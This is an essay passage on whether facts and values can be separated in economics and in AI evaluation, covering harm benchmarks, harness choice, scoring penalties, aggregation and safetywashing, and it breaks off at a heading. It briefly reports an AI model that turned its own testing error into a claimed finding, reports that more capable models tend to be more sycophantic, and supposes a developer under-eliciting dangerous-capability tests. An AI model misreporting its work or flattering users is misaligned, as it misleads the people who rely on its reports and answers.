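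Putnam also thinks people can acquire a thick concept only if they have shared the relevant point of view at some time. To keep using it well, they must be able to identify with that view "at least in imagination", but they don't have to still hold it. A historian of duelling can work out which remarks counted as an insult to a gentleman's honour while thinking the whole code was idiotic.

If Putnam is right, separatists can't always replace an evaluative concept with a neutral one that picks out the same cases. But someone who doesn't endorse the evaluation can still apply the concept, and can disagree with a colleague about whether a case falls under it. Nagel's characterising judgements are therefore still possible in this form, even if an appraisal helped to shape the concept.

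### What economists argue about

The economist Partha Dasgupta replied to Putnam's book in *What Do Economists Analyze and Why* (2005). Using the history of development economics, he argued that economists debating social policy speak or write as though they agree on values and differ over facts. That resembles Friedman's claim about citizens, but Dasgupta didn't conclude that economics was value-free. He thought its ethical foundations were so broad that the main ethical theories were special cases of them, and that economists now regarded those foundations as settled.

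Dasgupta had in mind work by Abram Bergson in 1938 and Paul Samuelson in 1947 on the social welfare function. Putnam and Walsh objected in two articles. In the shorter one, *A Response to Dasgupta* (2007), they accused him of seriously misreading Putnam on entanglement. In the longer one, *Facts, Theories, Values and Destitution in the Works of Sir Partha Dasgupta* (2007), they argued that Bergson and Samuelson had tried to help economists avoid ethical commitments altogether. They also praised Dasgupta's research on poverty for combining rigorous models with moral philosophy and humane values. Dasgupta responded in *Reply to Putnam and Walsh* (2007).

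Both sides have some support, because economists can discuss the general form of a social welfare function without saying which values it should contain. One reader may see the function as a broad ethical foundation, while another may think it leaves the choice of values to somebody else.

Even if Dasgupta was right about how economists talk, their values would still be there, and agreement would make them harder to notice. Dube and his critics can argue about restaurant jobs for years without asking whether it matters if low-paid people lose work, because they all assume that it does. AI developers' frameworks likewise focus on a short list of threats. As long as everyone accepts that list, an argument about test results will look like an argument about facts alone. This is why Myrdal distrusted conventions.

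### Is inflation 2%?

The philosopher Julian Reiss (2017), in *Fact-value entanglement in positive economics*, took the argument into the part of economics that is supposed to be free of values. He challenges the idea that people can make factual judgements independently of value judgements, and he looks for entanglement in how economists develop theories, form concepts, build models, and test and accept hypotheses. (Accepting a hypothesis involves deciding how much evidence is enough, which raises a separate problem known as inductive risk.)

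Reiss's conference abstract *In Defense of Alternative Facts* gives "The current inflation rate is 2%", which looks like a purely positive statement, as an example of a claim that nobody can establish without judging what is desirable. Suppose an economy has two households. The poorer one spends $100 a week, $40 of it on food, and the richer one spends $400, $60 of it on food. Food prices then rise by 6% and all other prices by 1%.

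The poorer household's costs rise by 3%, and the richer household's by 1.75%. An economist who pools all the spending, a fifth of which goes on food, reports inflation of 2%. A colleague who gives each household equal weight reports about 2.4%. Neither has made a mistake. The first figure is more informative about total spending, and the second about how the typical household is doing.

Both sides in the minimum wage studies were asking the same question, so data could settle their dispute over the denominator. But price data cannot settle which index is right until someone says what the index is for. A separatist will answer that the economists should publish both figures with their weights, as Robbins might have advised, so that each labelled figure is positive. That reply seems sound, but it gives up the idea that "the inflation rate" is a single fact that economists can measure.

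Reiss gives two further reasons to think that economics has few uncontroversial facts: results often change with small changes in context or specification, and economists have no accepted standards for testing claims. Neither reason involves values, so a stubborn disagreement is not always evidence that facts and values are entangled. Much of the dispute over minimum wages, for example, may come from problems like these.

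Davis (2024), in *Economics as a Normative Discipline*, uses Putnam's argument that facts and values are entangled to conclude that economics cannot escape values, but thinks it may still be objective. He compares mainstream economics with the capability approach, which judges well-being by what people are able to do and be, and asks whether the values within each are consistent with one another. A reader could also ask whether a developer's published goals are consistent with the values in its rubrics.

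### "Safe", "significant" and "low"

"Safe" seems to be a thick concept too. An operation that kills one patient in a hundred may be safe for heart surgery but far too dangerous for cosmetic surgery, so someone who knows only the death rate can't tell whether to call the operation safe.

Still, the factual and evaluative parts of "safe" are easier to separate than those of "cruel". A developer can list certain harms, set a limit on the probability of each, and call a model safe if it stays below every limit. The value judgments are then in the list and the limits, where readers can see them. This works best for catastrophes, because recognising a thousand deaths as a harm takes no subtle moral judgment, and investigators can count deaths without discussing why they matter.

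Listing specific everyday harms still requires value judgments. A chatbot might flatter a lonely man until he stops seeing his friends, while he enjoys every conversation and reports no distress. Like Putnam's corrupted youth, he may have suffered a serious harm without any pain, and a list of injuries would omit it. To include it, the developer would have to add something like "damage to a person's relationships", and its testers would need some idea of what a good relationship is.

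This treatment works differently on the two awkward sentences in the imaginary system card. The first is "It gives novices significant help." Suppose a model raises novices' success rate from 15% to 17%, in a trial large enough to rule out chance. Hardly anyone would call that significant help with baking bread, but many people would if the task were growing a dangerous pathogen. How large an effect must be to count as significant depends on how bad the consequences could be, so a tester who doesn't know why anyone is worried can't apply the word properly. With a rule such as "at least twice as likely to succeed", the tester doesn't have to make that judgement.

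The sentence "The risk is low" can be separated fairly cleanly into a value judgment and a factual estimate. "Risk" expresses a value judgment because people use the word only for outcomes they would rather avoid. They don't speak of the risk of winning the lottery, for example. So a developer has already evaluated the possible outcomes when it decides which ones to list as risks. Once it has named an outcome, such as deaths from an engineered pathogen within five years, forecasters can estimate the probability whether or not they share the developer's fears, and a published scale can define "low".

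An entanglement theorist will doubt that a shared definition is enough to make the separatist's two testers agree when they have opposite hopes for the model. Suppose they must judge whether a reply gives "meaningful help" with a pathogen, and the reply only warns the user about a common way of contaminating a sample. Their rubric doesn't cover such warnings, so to grade the reply, both testers have to think like someone who is afraid of an attack.

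Both testers may manage it. The one who wants the model released tomorrow can imagine the fearful point of view, just as the historian imagines the duellist's. If the two testers then give the same grade, that is enough to support the separatists' case. If they disagree, they can still ask factual questions, such as how much a biologist thinks the warning would help or what the rubric's author meant the phrase to cover. But the author may never have considered that question. The testers would then have to decide what the rubric ought to cover, and their own views about the danger could properly affect their decision.

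Following Myrdal's advice to state the value premise takes one line when the premise is "at least twice as likely". But the fullest possible statement of "meaningful help" may be a set of graded examples, and readers will need to partly understand what the developer fears to see why those examples belong together.

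## The case for keeping the distinction and declaring the values

Some writers accept that the factual and evaluative parts of words like "cruel" may be inseparable, but would still use the positive-normative distinction where it works and expect anyone who relies on a value judgement to say so. Philippe Mongin, David Colander and Huei-Chun Su, and the philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova all defend versions of this middle position, for rather different reasons.

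### Mongin's four theses

Mongin, in *Value Judgments and Value Neutrality in Economics* (2006), sorts views about values in economics into four:

- Strong neutrality: economists should never make value judgements in their professional work. Robbins is the main example.
- Weak neutrality: economists may make some, because the ones they need are few, easy to find and separable from everything else they say. Bergson and Samuelson thought so.
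- Strong non-neutrality: value judgements run through all of economics, and nobody can separate them from the facts. Mongin's example is Myrdal's *Value in Social Theory* (1958), although in *An American Dilemma* Myrdal had wanted to keep facts and values distinct.
- Weak non-neutrality: economists make many value judgements, some of them hard to spot or impossible to separate from facts, but plenty of economic statements contain none. This is Mongin's own view.

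Mongin argues against strong non-neutrality because some economic terms are plainly descriptive, such as tons of cement or income tax rates. He adds that an economist can study income inequality in France without feeling that it is good or bad. Most people who study inequality do have strong feelings about it, but Mongin considers this a fact about the profession that doesn't affect what its statements mean.

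Robbins based strong neutrality largely on Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". Mongin replies that an "ought" tells people what to do, whereas many value judgements, such as "this policy is better than that one", only rate something. So even if Hume was right, his argument would justify excluding only instructions from economics, not ratings. Robbins also assumed that keeping ethics out would keep values out, but economists make a non-ethical value judgement when they call a choice "rational".

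Mongin also separates evaluative statements from value judgements. A statement is evaluative if it uses an evaluative word, such as "good" or "just". Someone makes a value judgement only by sincerely asserting such a statement. An actor playing Hamlet speaks Hamlet's words with their usual meaning, but doesn't make a value judgement by speaking them. Mongin also imagines a central banker who, to influence the currency markets, announces that a slower recovery would be bad, though he privately thinks it would be good. His statement is evaluative, but he hasn't made the judgement it expresses.

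To classify a sentence in a system card as positive or normative, then, a reader has to ask whether it uses an evaluative word and whether the writer is making that value judgment. A reader may be unable to tell whether the writer is doing so in "the risk is acceptable". Mongin puts equivocal statements like this in a "buffer area" between positive and normative economics.

Thick concepts are in the buffer area too. In one of Mongin's examples, a development economist says that people who are well fed and have access to basic education and health care do not live in poverty. A critic answers that they do live in poverty if they can afford nothing more. More data on diets and schools wouldn't settle this seemingly factual dispute, because the two disagree about how bad such a life is. Mongin therefore rejects weak neutrality as well. In this example, the value judgement is part of the factual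 claim, so an economist can't list it separately.

Mongin has another reason, which matters to anyone who grades by someone else's standard. Weber thought a scholar could describe a trade unionist's values without adopting them. Mongin points out that the typical unionist's values may be inconsistent or incomplete. A scholar who wants a coherent picture has to drop some and add others, and he may well use his own values to choose. Graders do similar work when they guess whether a rubric's author would have counted a warning about contaminated samples as "meaningful help".

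### A rule to keep economists modest

Putnam associated the economists' distinction with logical positivism, but Colander and Su answer that it is older and had a more practical purpose. In 1836 the economist Nassau Senior wrote that an economist's conclusions "do not authorize him in adding a single syllable of advice". He reasoned that a statesman has to consider everything that affects the general welfare, while the economist has studied only one part of it. Mill also thought that someone who had studied only political economy would fail if he tried to apply it.

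On this reading, the distinction is a working rule against claiming more authority than the evidence supports. It doesn't depend on any theory about which statements are meaningful. Colander and Su think Robbins used it this way, to stop economists from presenting their own values as science. Since Robbins also left economists free to discuss ethics, he may have been less extreme than Mongin's account suggests.

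Colander and Su concede that the rule doesn't remove entanglement, since even the idea of a preference involves values. They reply that a theorist works like a technician, who can derive what follows from a different set of preferences. They worry that economists forget this and treat results that depend on a model's assumptions as simply true. A developer would make the same mistake if it tested a chatbot on 200 scripted conversations and announced that the chatbot was safe for teenagers.

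This is good advice, but it mostly covers assumptions that researchers already know they are making, so it gives them little help in finding a value judgement they have never noticed.

### Mixed claims

Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?* (2018), calls sentences such as "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being" mixed claims. A mixed claim is an empirical claim about a cause or a correlation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement. In the commuting example, the judgement is about what it is for a life to go well. "This model gives harmful medical advice more often than that one" has the same structure.

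The value judgement can determine the finding. Some psychologists measure well-being by people's emotions, and others by how satisfied people are with their lives overall. Alexandrova cites a 2010 article by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton, who found that a high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. So whether a high income improves well-being depends on which of the two a researcher counts as well-being.

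Alexandrova thinks mixed claims belong in science, but she sees two dangers. Scientists may fail to notice the value judgement, which she calls inattention. Or they may rely on one that the people they study have good reason to reject, which she calls imposition. She proposes three rules:

1. Find the value judgements in the measure and state them, and acknowledge the alternatives.
2. Check whether the finding still holds under other people's values.
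3. If it does not, consult the people concerned, including researchers, those who will use the results and those whom the results will affect.

Britain's Office for National Statistics held a consultation of this kind between 2010 and 2012, asking the public what a measure of national well-being should include. It ended up combining happiness and life satisfaction with objective indicators such as life expectancy and educational achievement.

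### Four levels of "harmful medical advice"

AI researchers have begun to borrow from the same literature. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Making Intelligence*, compared AI benchmarks with IQ tests. They used work on thick concepts to argue that people who create benchmarks can't avoid relying on values, and should document them. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a procedure that would help. They adapted it from political science, where researchers have long had to measure contested concepts such as democracy. It has four levels:

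- The background concept is the whole range of things people mean by a term.
- The systematised concept is one explicit definition, which connects the term to things that people can observe.
- The instruments are the tools for applying that definition, such as rubrics, graders and scoring rules.
- The measurements are the results.

The claim that a model "gives harmful medical advice" draws on a broad background concept of harm. A patient might call advice harmful because it gave the wrong dose, frightened her needlessly, sent her to an expensive clinic, or told her to see a doctor she had already said she couldn't see. At this level, the developer makes a value choice by deciding whose complaints to take seriously. A developer that consults only its lawyers will probably list different harms from one that also asks patients.

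The benchmark in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) is a real example of the systematised concept. It used 100 cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Experts judged whether each action a doctor might take would bring the patient more benefit than harm. Recommending a bad action or leaving out a good one counted as harm, but financial harm did not.

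Counting omissions as errors greatly affected the results. Depending on the AI system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases carried a potential for severe harm, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser who always did nothing, and found a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. If they had counted only bad recommendations, this adviser would have had no errors.

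The researchers used a rubric of 4,249 possible actions. Three doctors rated each action from 1 to 9, and an AI grader compared the systems' advice with the rubric. An error counted as severe only if all three doctors had rated it severe, and otherwise it received a lower grade. This rule prevents one doctor's eccentric rating from inflating the figures, but it also excludes from the headline rate any error that only two doctors considered severe. Anyone choosing between unanimity and a majority has to decide whether overcounting severe errors is worse than undercounting them.

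Measuring also requires testers to choose the cases and decide how to handle awkward results. Wu and colleagues used questions from doctors, so their percentages are a poor guide to what the same systems would tell a worried parent. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) used mostly patients' questions, in scenarios designed to make safety training conflict with good medicine. It scored each reply for harm by omission from 0 to 4, with 4 the worst.

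One of the six models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, returned some blank replies, apparently because it reached its length limit before writing any text. When each blank reply was scored as 4, the model averaged 1.13 and came fifth. When blank replies were excluded, it averaged 0.64 and came first. Gringras had planned in advance to exclude them, which makes sense for studying the model's medical judgement, but a blank reply doesn't help a patient in an emergency, whatever its cause.

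Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Readers then have to infer the definition from code and instructions to graders, which most patients will never read. If testers write out the systematised concept separately, people without technical training can argue about it. Wallach and colleagues give the example of a test for text that demeans social groups, and suggest that people with disabilities might point out that its definition leaves out calling them "inspirational".

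### "If harm means H"

With these levels written down, testers can report that if harm means H and is scored by rubric R with cut-off t, the rate is x.

Suppose that testers collect 200 of a model's replies to medical questions. Ten contain a dangerous recommendation, thirty leave out something vital, and four of these do both. A tester who counts only dangerous recommendations reports a harm rate of 5%. A tester who also counts omissions finds 36 harmful replies, or 18%. Both results can be true, though they seem to contradict each other until each tester states what counts as harm. The model's replies are harmful 5% of the time if only dangerous recommendations count, and 18% of the time if vital omissions count too.

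People who reject H can still accept the sentence. A doctor who thinks it absurd to ignore omissions can agree that the rate is 5% if harm means only dangerous recommendations. People can also accept the sentence while rejecting the cut-off. If the testers required three doctors instead of two to agree that a reply was harmful, the rate would probably fall even though no doctor had changed their mind about any reply.

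However, the word "if" doesn't automatically remove the value judgement. If H is "advice that does more harm than good", the definition of harm still relies on the word "harm". Testers can avoid this by defining H as whatever a particular panel rates as harmful, since anyone can check the panel's ratings.

But this solution has a drawback, which also came up in an older dispute in economics. Several economists at the London School of Economics tried to make "better for everyone" purely positive by redefining it as "what everyone would choose". Mongin objects that this took away the theoretical significance of the results. Patients could make a similar complaint about the panel. They want to know whether the advice would hurt them, and the panel's ratings matter to them only as a guide to that.

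The conditional form also leaves open who chooses H. Alexandrova, who treats it as the natural way to carry out Nagel's proposal for a value-free social science, considers three answers. For medical advice, they would work out as follows:

- Testers could adopt the public's idea of harm, but members of the public disagree with one another.
- They could report a rate for every idea of harm, but there are too many, and picking the plausible ones takes a value judgement.
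- They could leave the choice to philosophers or democratic decision-makers.

Alexandrova rejects this last answer partly because such choices come up throughout the research. She also thinks that scientists learn about values by studying facts. For example, a doctor who has seen patients have seizures after suddenly stopping a sedative has good reason to think that refusing to discuss tapering can be harmful. Alexandrova concludes that scientists should not try to replace all mixed claims with conditional ones. A developer could accept this and still publish the conditional sentence alongside the plain one to show readers what the plain one assumes.

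Probably no one could list every choice, either. Besides H, R and t, the rate depends on the sample of questions, the grader and the wording of the prompts. Wu and colleagues noticed that their AI grader was very strict and often marked an action as missing when a system had implied it without stating it. Another team might have overlooked this. If graded examples form part of the definition, as they may for "meaningful help", no single sentence can state it in full. A more realistic aim is to list the choices that would change the answer.

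### Declaring a value and justifying it

One objection is that declaring a value doesn't justify it. A developer could announce that by "harm" it means only harm for which a court might hold it liable, and every conditional sentence it published could still be true. Alexandrova agrees that openness alone doesn't prevent values from being imposed on people, which is why she also calls for consultation. In *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, a post on The Brains Blog, she writes that the legitimacy of the science of well-being depends on making the value judgements openly, involving the relevant people and paying attention to conflicts between values, not on getting well-being "right".

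Consultation can also go wrong. Healthy people might outvote patients with a rare disease, and a company that chooses the participants can often predict what they will recommend. A developer that wants to define harmful medical advice can at least find patients and doctors to ask, but an engineered pathogen could kill almost anyone, so it is much less clear who should speak for the people at risk.

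The objection is therefore correct, and a developer that has declared its values still has to argue for them. But critics can't dispute the decision to ignore omissions until they know the developer made it.

### Too many conditions

Another objection is that a result with nine "if" clauses is useless to the public, because few people will read them all and journalists will cut them. Alexandrova's rule about checking other people's values can shorten the list, since a finding that holds with or without a condition doesn't need to state it. In Gringras's test, Meta's Llama 4 had the worst average for omissions, at 2.28, whether or not GPT-5.2's blank replies counted. A headline about Llama 4 could therefore leave out how those replies were treated, which a headline about GPT-5.2 would have to mention. A report that all the AI systems in Wu and colleagues' study did better than doing nothing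 would also need to say that omissions counted as harm.

People use the inflation rate without reading how statisticians weight the prices, though anyone can look up the weights. A developer could likewise put "18%, counting omissions" on the first page of a system card and the full definition in an appendix.

This works only if the press release keeps the words "counting omissions". Testers can also check only the alternatives that occur to them. If all the definitions they try come from doctors, a finding may hold under all of them and still fail under a definition that patients would have proposed.

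## Whether capability scores are free of value judgements

Separating facts from values is hard when measuring medical harm, because doctors and patients can disagree about what harm is. If any AI evaluation is free of value judgements, it should be a capability test with right answers. A multiple-choice question about proteins has an answer key, and a computer program either passes its checks or fails them.

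An evaluator has to choose the tasks, decide how much help the model gets, define success, pick the people to compare it with, and combine the results. Facts about the model don't determine these choices, but a choice can depend on a purpose without depending on a value. For example, a surveyor may measure a field's area for a farmer and its perimeter for a fencing contractor without judging whether the field is good.

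The separatists' two testers, who ask the same question but hope for opposite results, can help distinguish a purpose from a value. A choice expresses only a purpose if both testers would make it, and a value if they would choose differently because they care about different things.

### Choosing the tasks

OpenAI built the benchmark in *GDPval* (2025) from the work of 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues call it a mistake to choose sectors this way. They expect AI to affect some parts of the economy far more than others, so their benchmark includes chip design and quantitative trading but leaves out government and real estate. They argue that anyone who wants to track the most advanced models should test them where they will have the most impact. This is a rule for reaching an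 end, like those in Keynes's art, and someone who thinks quantitative trading is a waste of talent can accept it.

So the two benchmarks differ mainly in purpose. OpenAI describes its tasks as "economically valuable", which readers can take as a positive description, since GDP mostly counts what people pay for, such as a nurse's work but not a son's unpaid care for his father. Calling the same tasks simply "valuable" would express a view about which work matters.

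Other poor choices of task have nothing to do with values, and people have the same reason to fix them whether they love AI or fear it. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences. One of their examples is a benchmark that reuses questions from a no-calculator mathematics exam. The examiners will have picked numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so the score is a poor guide to how well a model calculates with harder numbers. About 12% of the benchmarks relied entirely on data that was easy to get, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

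### Drawing out the best performance

Elicitation can change a score substantially. In the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, a model plays unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. Its score depends partly on how many actions it needs compared with human players. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, connects the model to the games through a harness, software that controls what the model sees and remembers.

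OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with ARC Prize's harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the score rose to 38.3% when the model could keep its reasoning and summarise older material. The Decoder reported ARC Prize's reply that it uses a standard setup without any company's special settings so that comparisons are fair.

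By September ARC Prize was publishing both kinds of result. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's next model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's memory features. ARC Prize treats the first score as showing how models compare through the same minimal interface, and the second as showing how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it.

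Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in November, but only with the adapter. Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a higher 79% with that harness, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. But ARC Prize's published results table uses the higher figures and puts Astra first, by 100% to 97.72%.

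The choice between harnesses reflects what the score will be used for. A firm buying an assistant needs the adapter score if its staff would use the model that way, while a researcher comparing models under equal conditions may prefer the standard score. Neither has to say which model ought to win. "Fair" means little more than "comparable" here, although it sounds like a moral word.

A value judgement enters when testers decide how long to keep trying, since no setup is certain to bring out everything a model can do. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes one stopping point, which is to run each model in the strongest industry software for its family with only minor changes, because people deploy models in much the same way. That is sensible for measuring paid work, but testers looking for the ability to design a pathogen have good reason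 to go further, because missing that ability would be much worse than missing skill at bookkeeping.

### What counts as success

About four-fifths of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used, at least in part, exact matching, where an answer is right only if it matches an answer key. Most office work has no answer key. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, such as designing charts and planning experiments. In its first trial, a researcher counted a task as complete only if he would want to use the result.

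In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) replaced this personal standard with a rubric of the items Epoch would judge an employee on. The two leading models met 65% of the items on average. All the tasks still counted as failures, because Epoch would have rejected work of that quality from a person or sent it back.

So 65% and zero describe the same work, one as a share of rubric items and the other as a share of tasks. The zero also depends on which tasks Epoch kept. Epoch had dropped a simple chart task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt. A reader who didn't know this would underestimate how much of Epoch's work the models could do.

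Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found in November that none of six models met the standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks.

Some failures are easy to recognise whatever one's values. In one of the earlier experiments, GPT-6 Astra set too low a text limit for the models it was testing, so 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. By contrast, when Hong and colleagues call one of Fable 5.1's charts cluttered, their judgement depends on what a chart is for, and perhaps partly on taste. A grader who likes dense charts could find that this one fails Epoch's standard without thinking it a bad chart.

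### A wrong answer or none

Even a quiz with an answer key raises a problem if the model may say that it doesn't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions that a model failed to answer correctly and calculates how often it guessed instead of declining. The firm calls this the "hallucination rate". *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. A model that declined every question would get 0%, the best possible rate.

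Suppose two models take a quiz of 100 questions. The first gets 60 right and 30 wrong, and declines 10. The second gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and declines 40. The first gives more correct answers, but its hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of the questions it didn't get right) is 75%, against 20% for the second. If each right answer earns one mark and wrong answers carry no penalty, the first model wins by 60 to 50. With a penalty of one mark per wrong answer, the second wins by 40 to 30. With a penalty of half a mark, they tie at 45.

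The right penalty for a wrong answer can't be worked out from the answer sheets, because it depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than none. In a pub quiz it may be no worse, but a nurse checking a dose would much rather see a blank. Specifying that the test is for nurses narrows the disagreement but doesn't end it, because two hospitals may still weigh a delay against a dangerous mistake differently. Since the penalty expresses a value judgement, someone who wants to keep facts and values separate would publish the counts of right, wrong and declined answers, which don't express one.

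### Which humans?

A comparison with people depends heavily on which people are tested. For ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark in the series, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten ordinary members of the public tried each task and at least two of them solved it. This shows that untrained people can solve the tasks, but not that a typical person would solve most of them.

For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public. It set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the players who completed that level, so players who gave up don't affect it. GPT-6 Astra, with the adapter, used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. OpenAI estimated from the gameplay logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the benchmark's own scale, even though people can solve all the games.

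These figures don't conflict, but a writer who wants the model to look good will pick a different one from a writer who wants it to look bad. The better choice again depends on the purpose. An employer wants a comparison with the people who now do the job, whereas a biosecurity tester may want one with novices. Only about a third of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues included any human baseline.

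### Adding up the scores

Suppose model A scores 90 in coding and 40 in biology, while model B scores 60 and 65. Their order depends on how someone combines the two subjects:

| Method | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 65 | 62.5 |
| Coding 40%, biology 60% | 60 | 63 |
| Coding 70%, biology 30% | 75 | 61.5 |
| Equal weights, geometric mean | 60 | 62.4 |

With an ordinary average, A leads whenever coding gets more than five-elevenths (about 45%) of the weight. The ranking also depends on the type of average, even with equal weights, which look neutral. An ordinary average then favours A, but the geometric mean, here the square root of the product of the two scores, puts B ahead because it penalises uneven performance. The geometric mean would suit someone who thinks a good model should have no serious gaps.

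Government statisticians have the same problem when they combine thousands of prices into one inflation rate. They mostly base the weights on household spending. If households spend ten times as much on rent as on shoes, rent counts ten times as much, so the statisticians don't have to decide whether housing matters more than footwear. But weighting by money is itself a choice, and it gives richer households more influence over the figure, as in the earlier example with two households.

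A developer could copy the statisticians and weight each subject by how often customers ask about it. If 70% of requests concerned coding and 30% biology, model A would lead model B by 75 to 61.5, and the average would describe how well each model serves its customers as a group. That average would be little use to someone worried about biological weapons, who would look only at the biology scores and find B more alarming. Weighting by customer requests is wrong for that reader because a single user could cause the disaster.

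Real indices disagree in the same way. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's overall index by 166 to 164, but trailed it in software engineering by 164 to 167. Artificial Analysis put Fable 5.1 first on its top two indices, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*. These rankings could all be correct. A firm that wants help with software could ignore the overall scores and use the software engineering score.

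### Scores with the wrong name

Even if every answer was marked correctly, it may be wrong to call the score a measure of "reasoning" or "safety". Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept it is said to measure. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 78% of benchmarks came with a definition of what they tested, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Just over half of the benchmarks came with evidence of validity, and only 16% with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models. The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out many of the tests that companies publish themselves.

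People can disagree about a definition without disagreeing about values. Two researchers may disagree about whether repeating a memorised solution is "reasoning" while wanting all the same things from AI. "Harmlessness", another contested term in the review, is much harder to define without deciding what is bad.

Even so, a purely factual check can show that an approving label is misleading. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether "safety" benchmarks measured anything beyond general ability. They used 12 ordinary benchmarks to give each of 26 chat models a capability score, then correlated the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% would mean identical rankings, and a negative one that more capable models tended to do worse on the safety benchmark.

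Scores on ETHICS, which tests whether models recognise everyday moral norms, had an 82% correlation with capability, and scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether they avoid common misconceptions, had an 81% correlation. Ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with one another at only about 68% on average. A developer could therefore expect a larger, more capable model to do better on both safety tests, and present the improvement as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. Resistance to sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer, had a −67% correlation with capability, so more capable models were generally more sycophantic. Three tests of bias correlated only weakly with capability.

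The choice of formula mattered too. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, in its simplest form, averages the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. A model that always states 50% confidence and is right half the time scores 0.25, while one that always states 90% and is right 90% of the time scores 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the difference comes from accuracy, which the Brier score rewards along with calibration. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between Brier scores and accuracy, but only 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

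The capability score avoids one kind of value judgement. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, set the weights by finding the combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most, so nobody had to decide whether mathematics matters more than medicine. But the weights still depend on which 12 benchmarks were included, and they don't measure how much the differences between models matter.

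A high correlation doesn't prove that a test is irrelevant to safety, since understanding moral norms may well make a model safer. The correlations may also have changed since 2024 with newer models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts two related checks from psychology to 56 AI benchmarks. One is whether a test agrees with others that supposedly measure the same thing, and the other is whether it differs from tests of other things. Both checks can show that a test's label is misleading, but they can't settle what people should want from AI.

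### A number without its protocol

Separatists reply to all these examples that the score is a fact once the testers have fixed the protocol, which is the full set of choices behind a test, from the tasks to the method of adding up the results. Both testers should get about 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with the standard harness, whatever result they hope for. This reply seems right, even where the protocol contains a value judgement such as the penalty for wrong answers. But it requires the conditional form, in which the finding states the protocol it depends on.

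Headlines often omit the protocol. The opening of OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 without mentioning the adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that ARC Prize had published both scores that day. But ARC Prize's results table lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95%, and has no column for the harness. A reader could easily conclude that OpenAI's models had gained 92 points in eight weeks. With the standard harness for both, the gain was about 55 points, which is still very large.

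A score reported without its harness is incomplete, but that doesn't make it a value judgement. Saying "GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%" is like saying "the train takes two hours" when only the express does. The company may have chosen that number to look good, but anyone who learns about the harness can correct the impression without arguing about values.

Outsiders can make that correction only if the developer or tester publishes enough detail. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a review of 52 studies on how to evaluate AI, found agreement that reporting is a weak point. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch looked at eight benchmarks in October 2026. It verified one, found three flawed, and had too little information to judge the other four.

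The missing details matter more when a developer has reasons to want high scores on some tests and low scores on others. It wants customers to see how capable its model is, but a low score for dangerous abilities would let it avoid the stronger safeguards required when a model reaches a capability threshold. Suppose it used an adapter for the tests in its advertisements and a minimal harness for its biological weapons tests. Each score would be accurate for its protocol, but a reader who saw both protocols might ask why the company had worked harder to show that the model was useful than to find out whether it was dangerous.

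## Whether harm and misalignment can be scored without value judgements

A virology quiz has an answer key, but no key lists which of a chatbot's replies are harmful. Testers instead use a rubric and a judge, which is usually another AI model because there are too many replies for people to read. Separatists hope that everyone who follows the rubric will reach the same score, while entanglement theorists expect the judge to need some opinion about harm to apply the rubric at all.

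### Five scorers for the same replies

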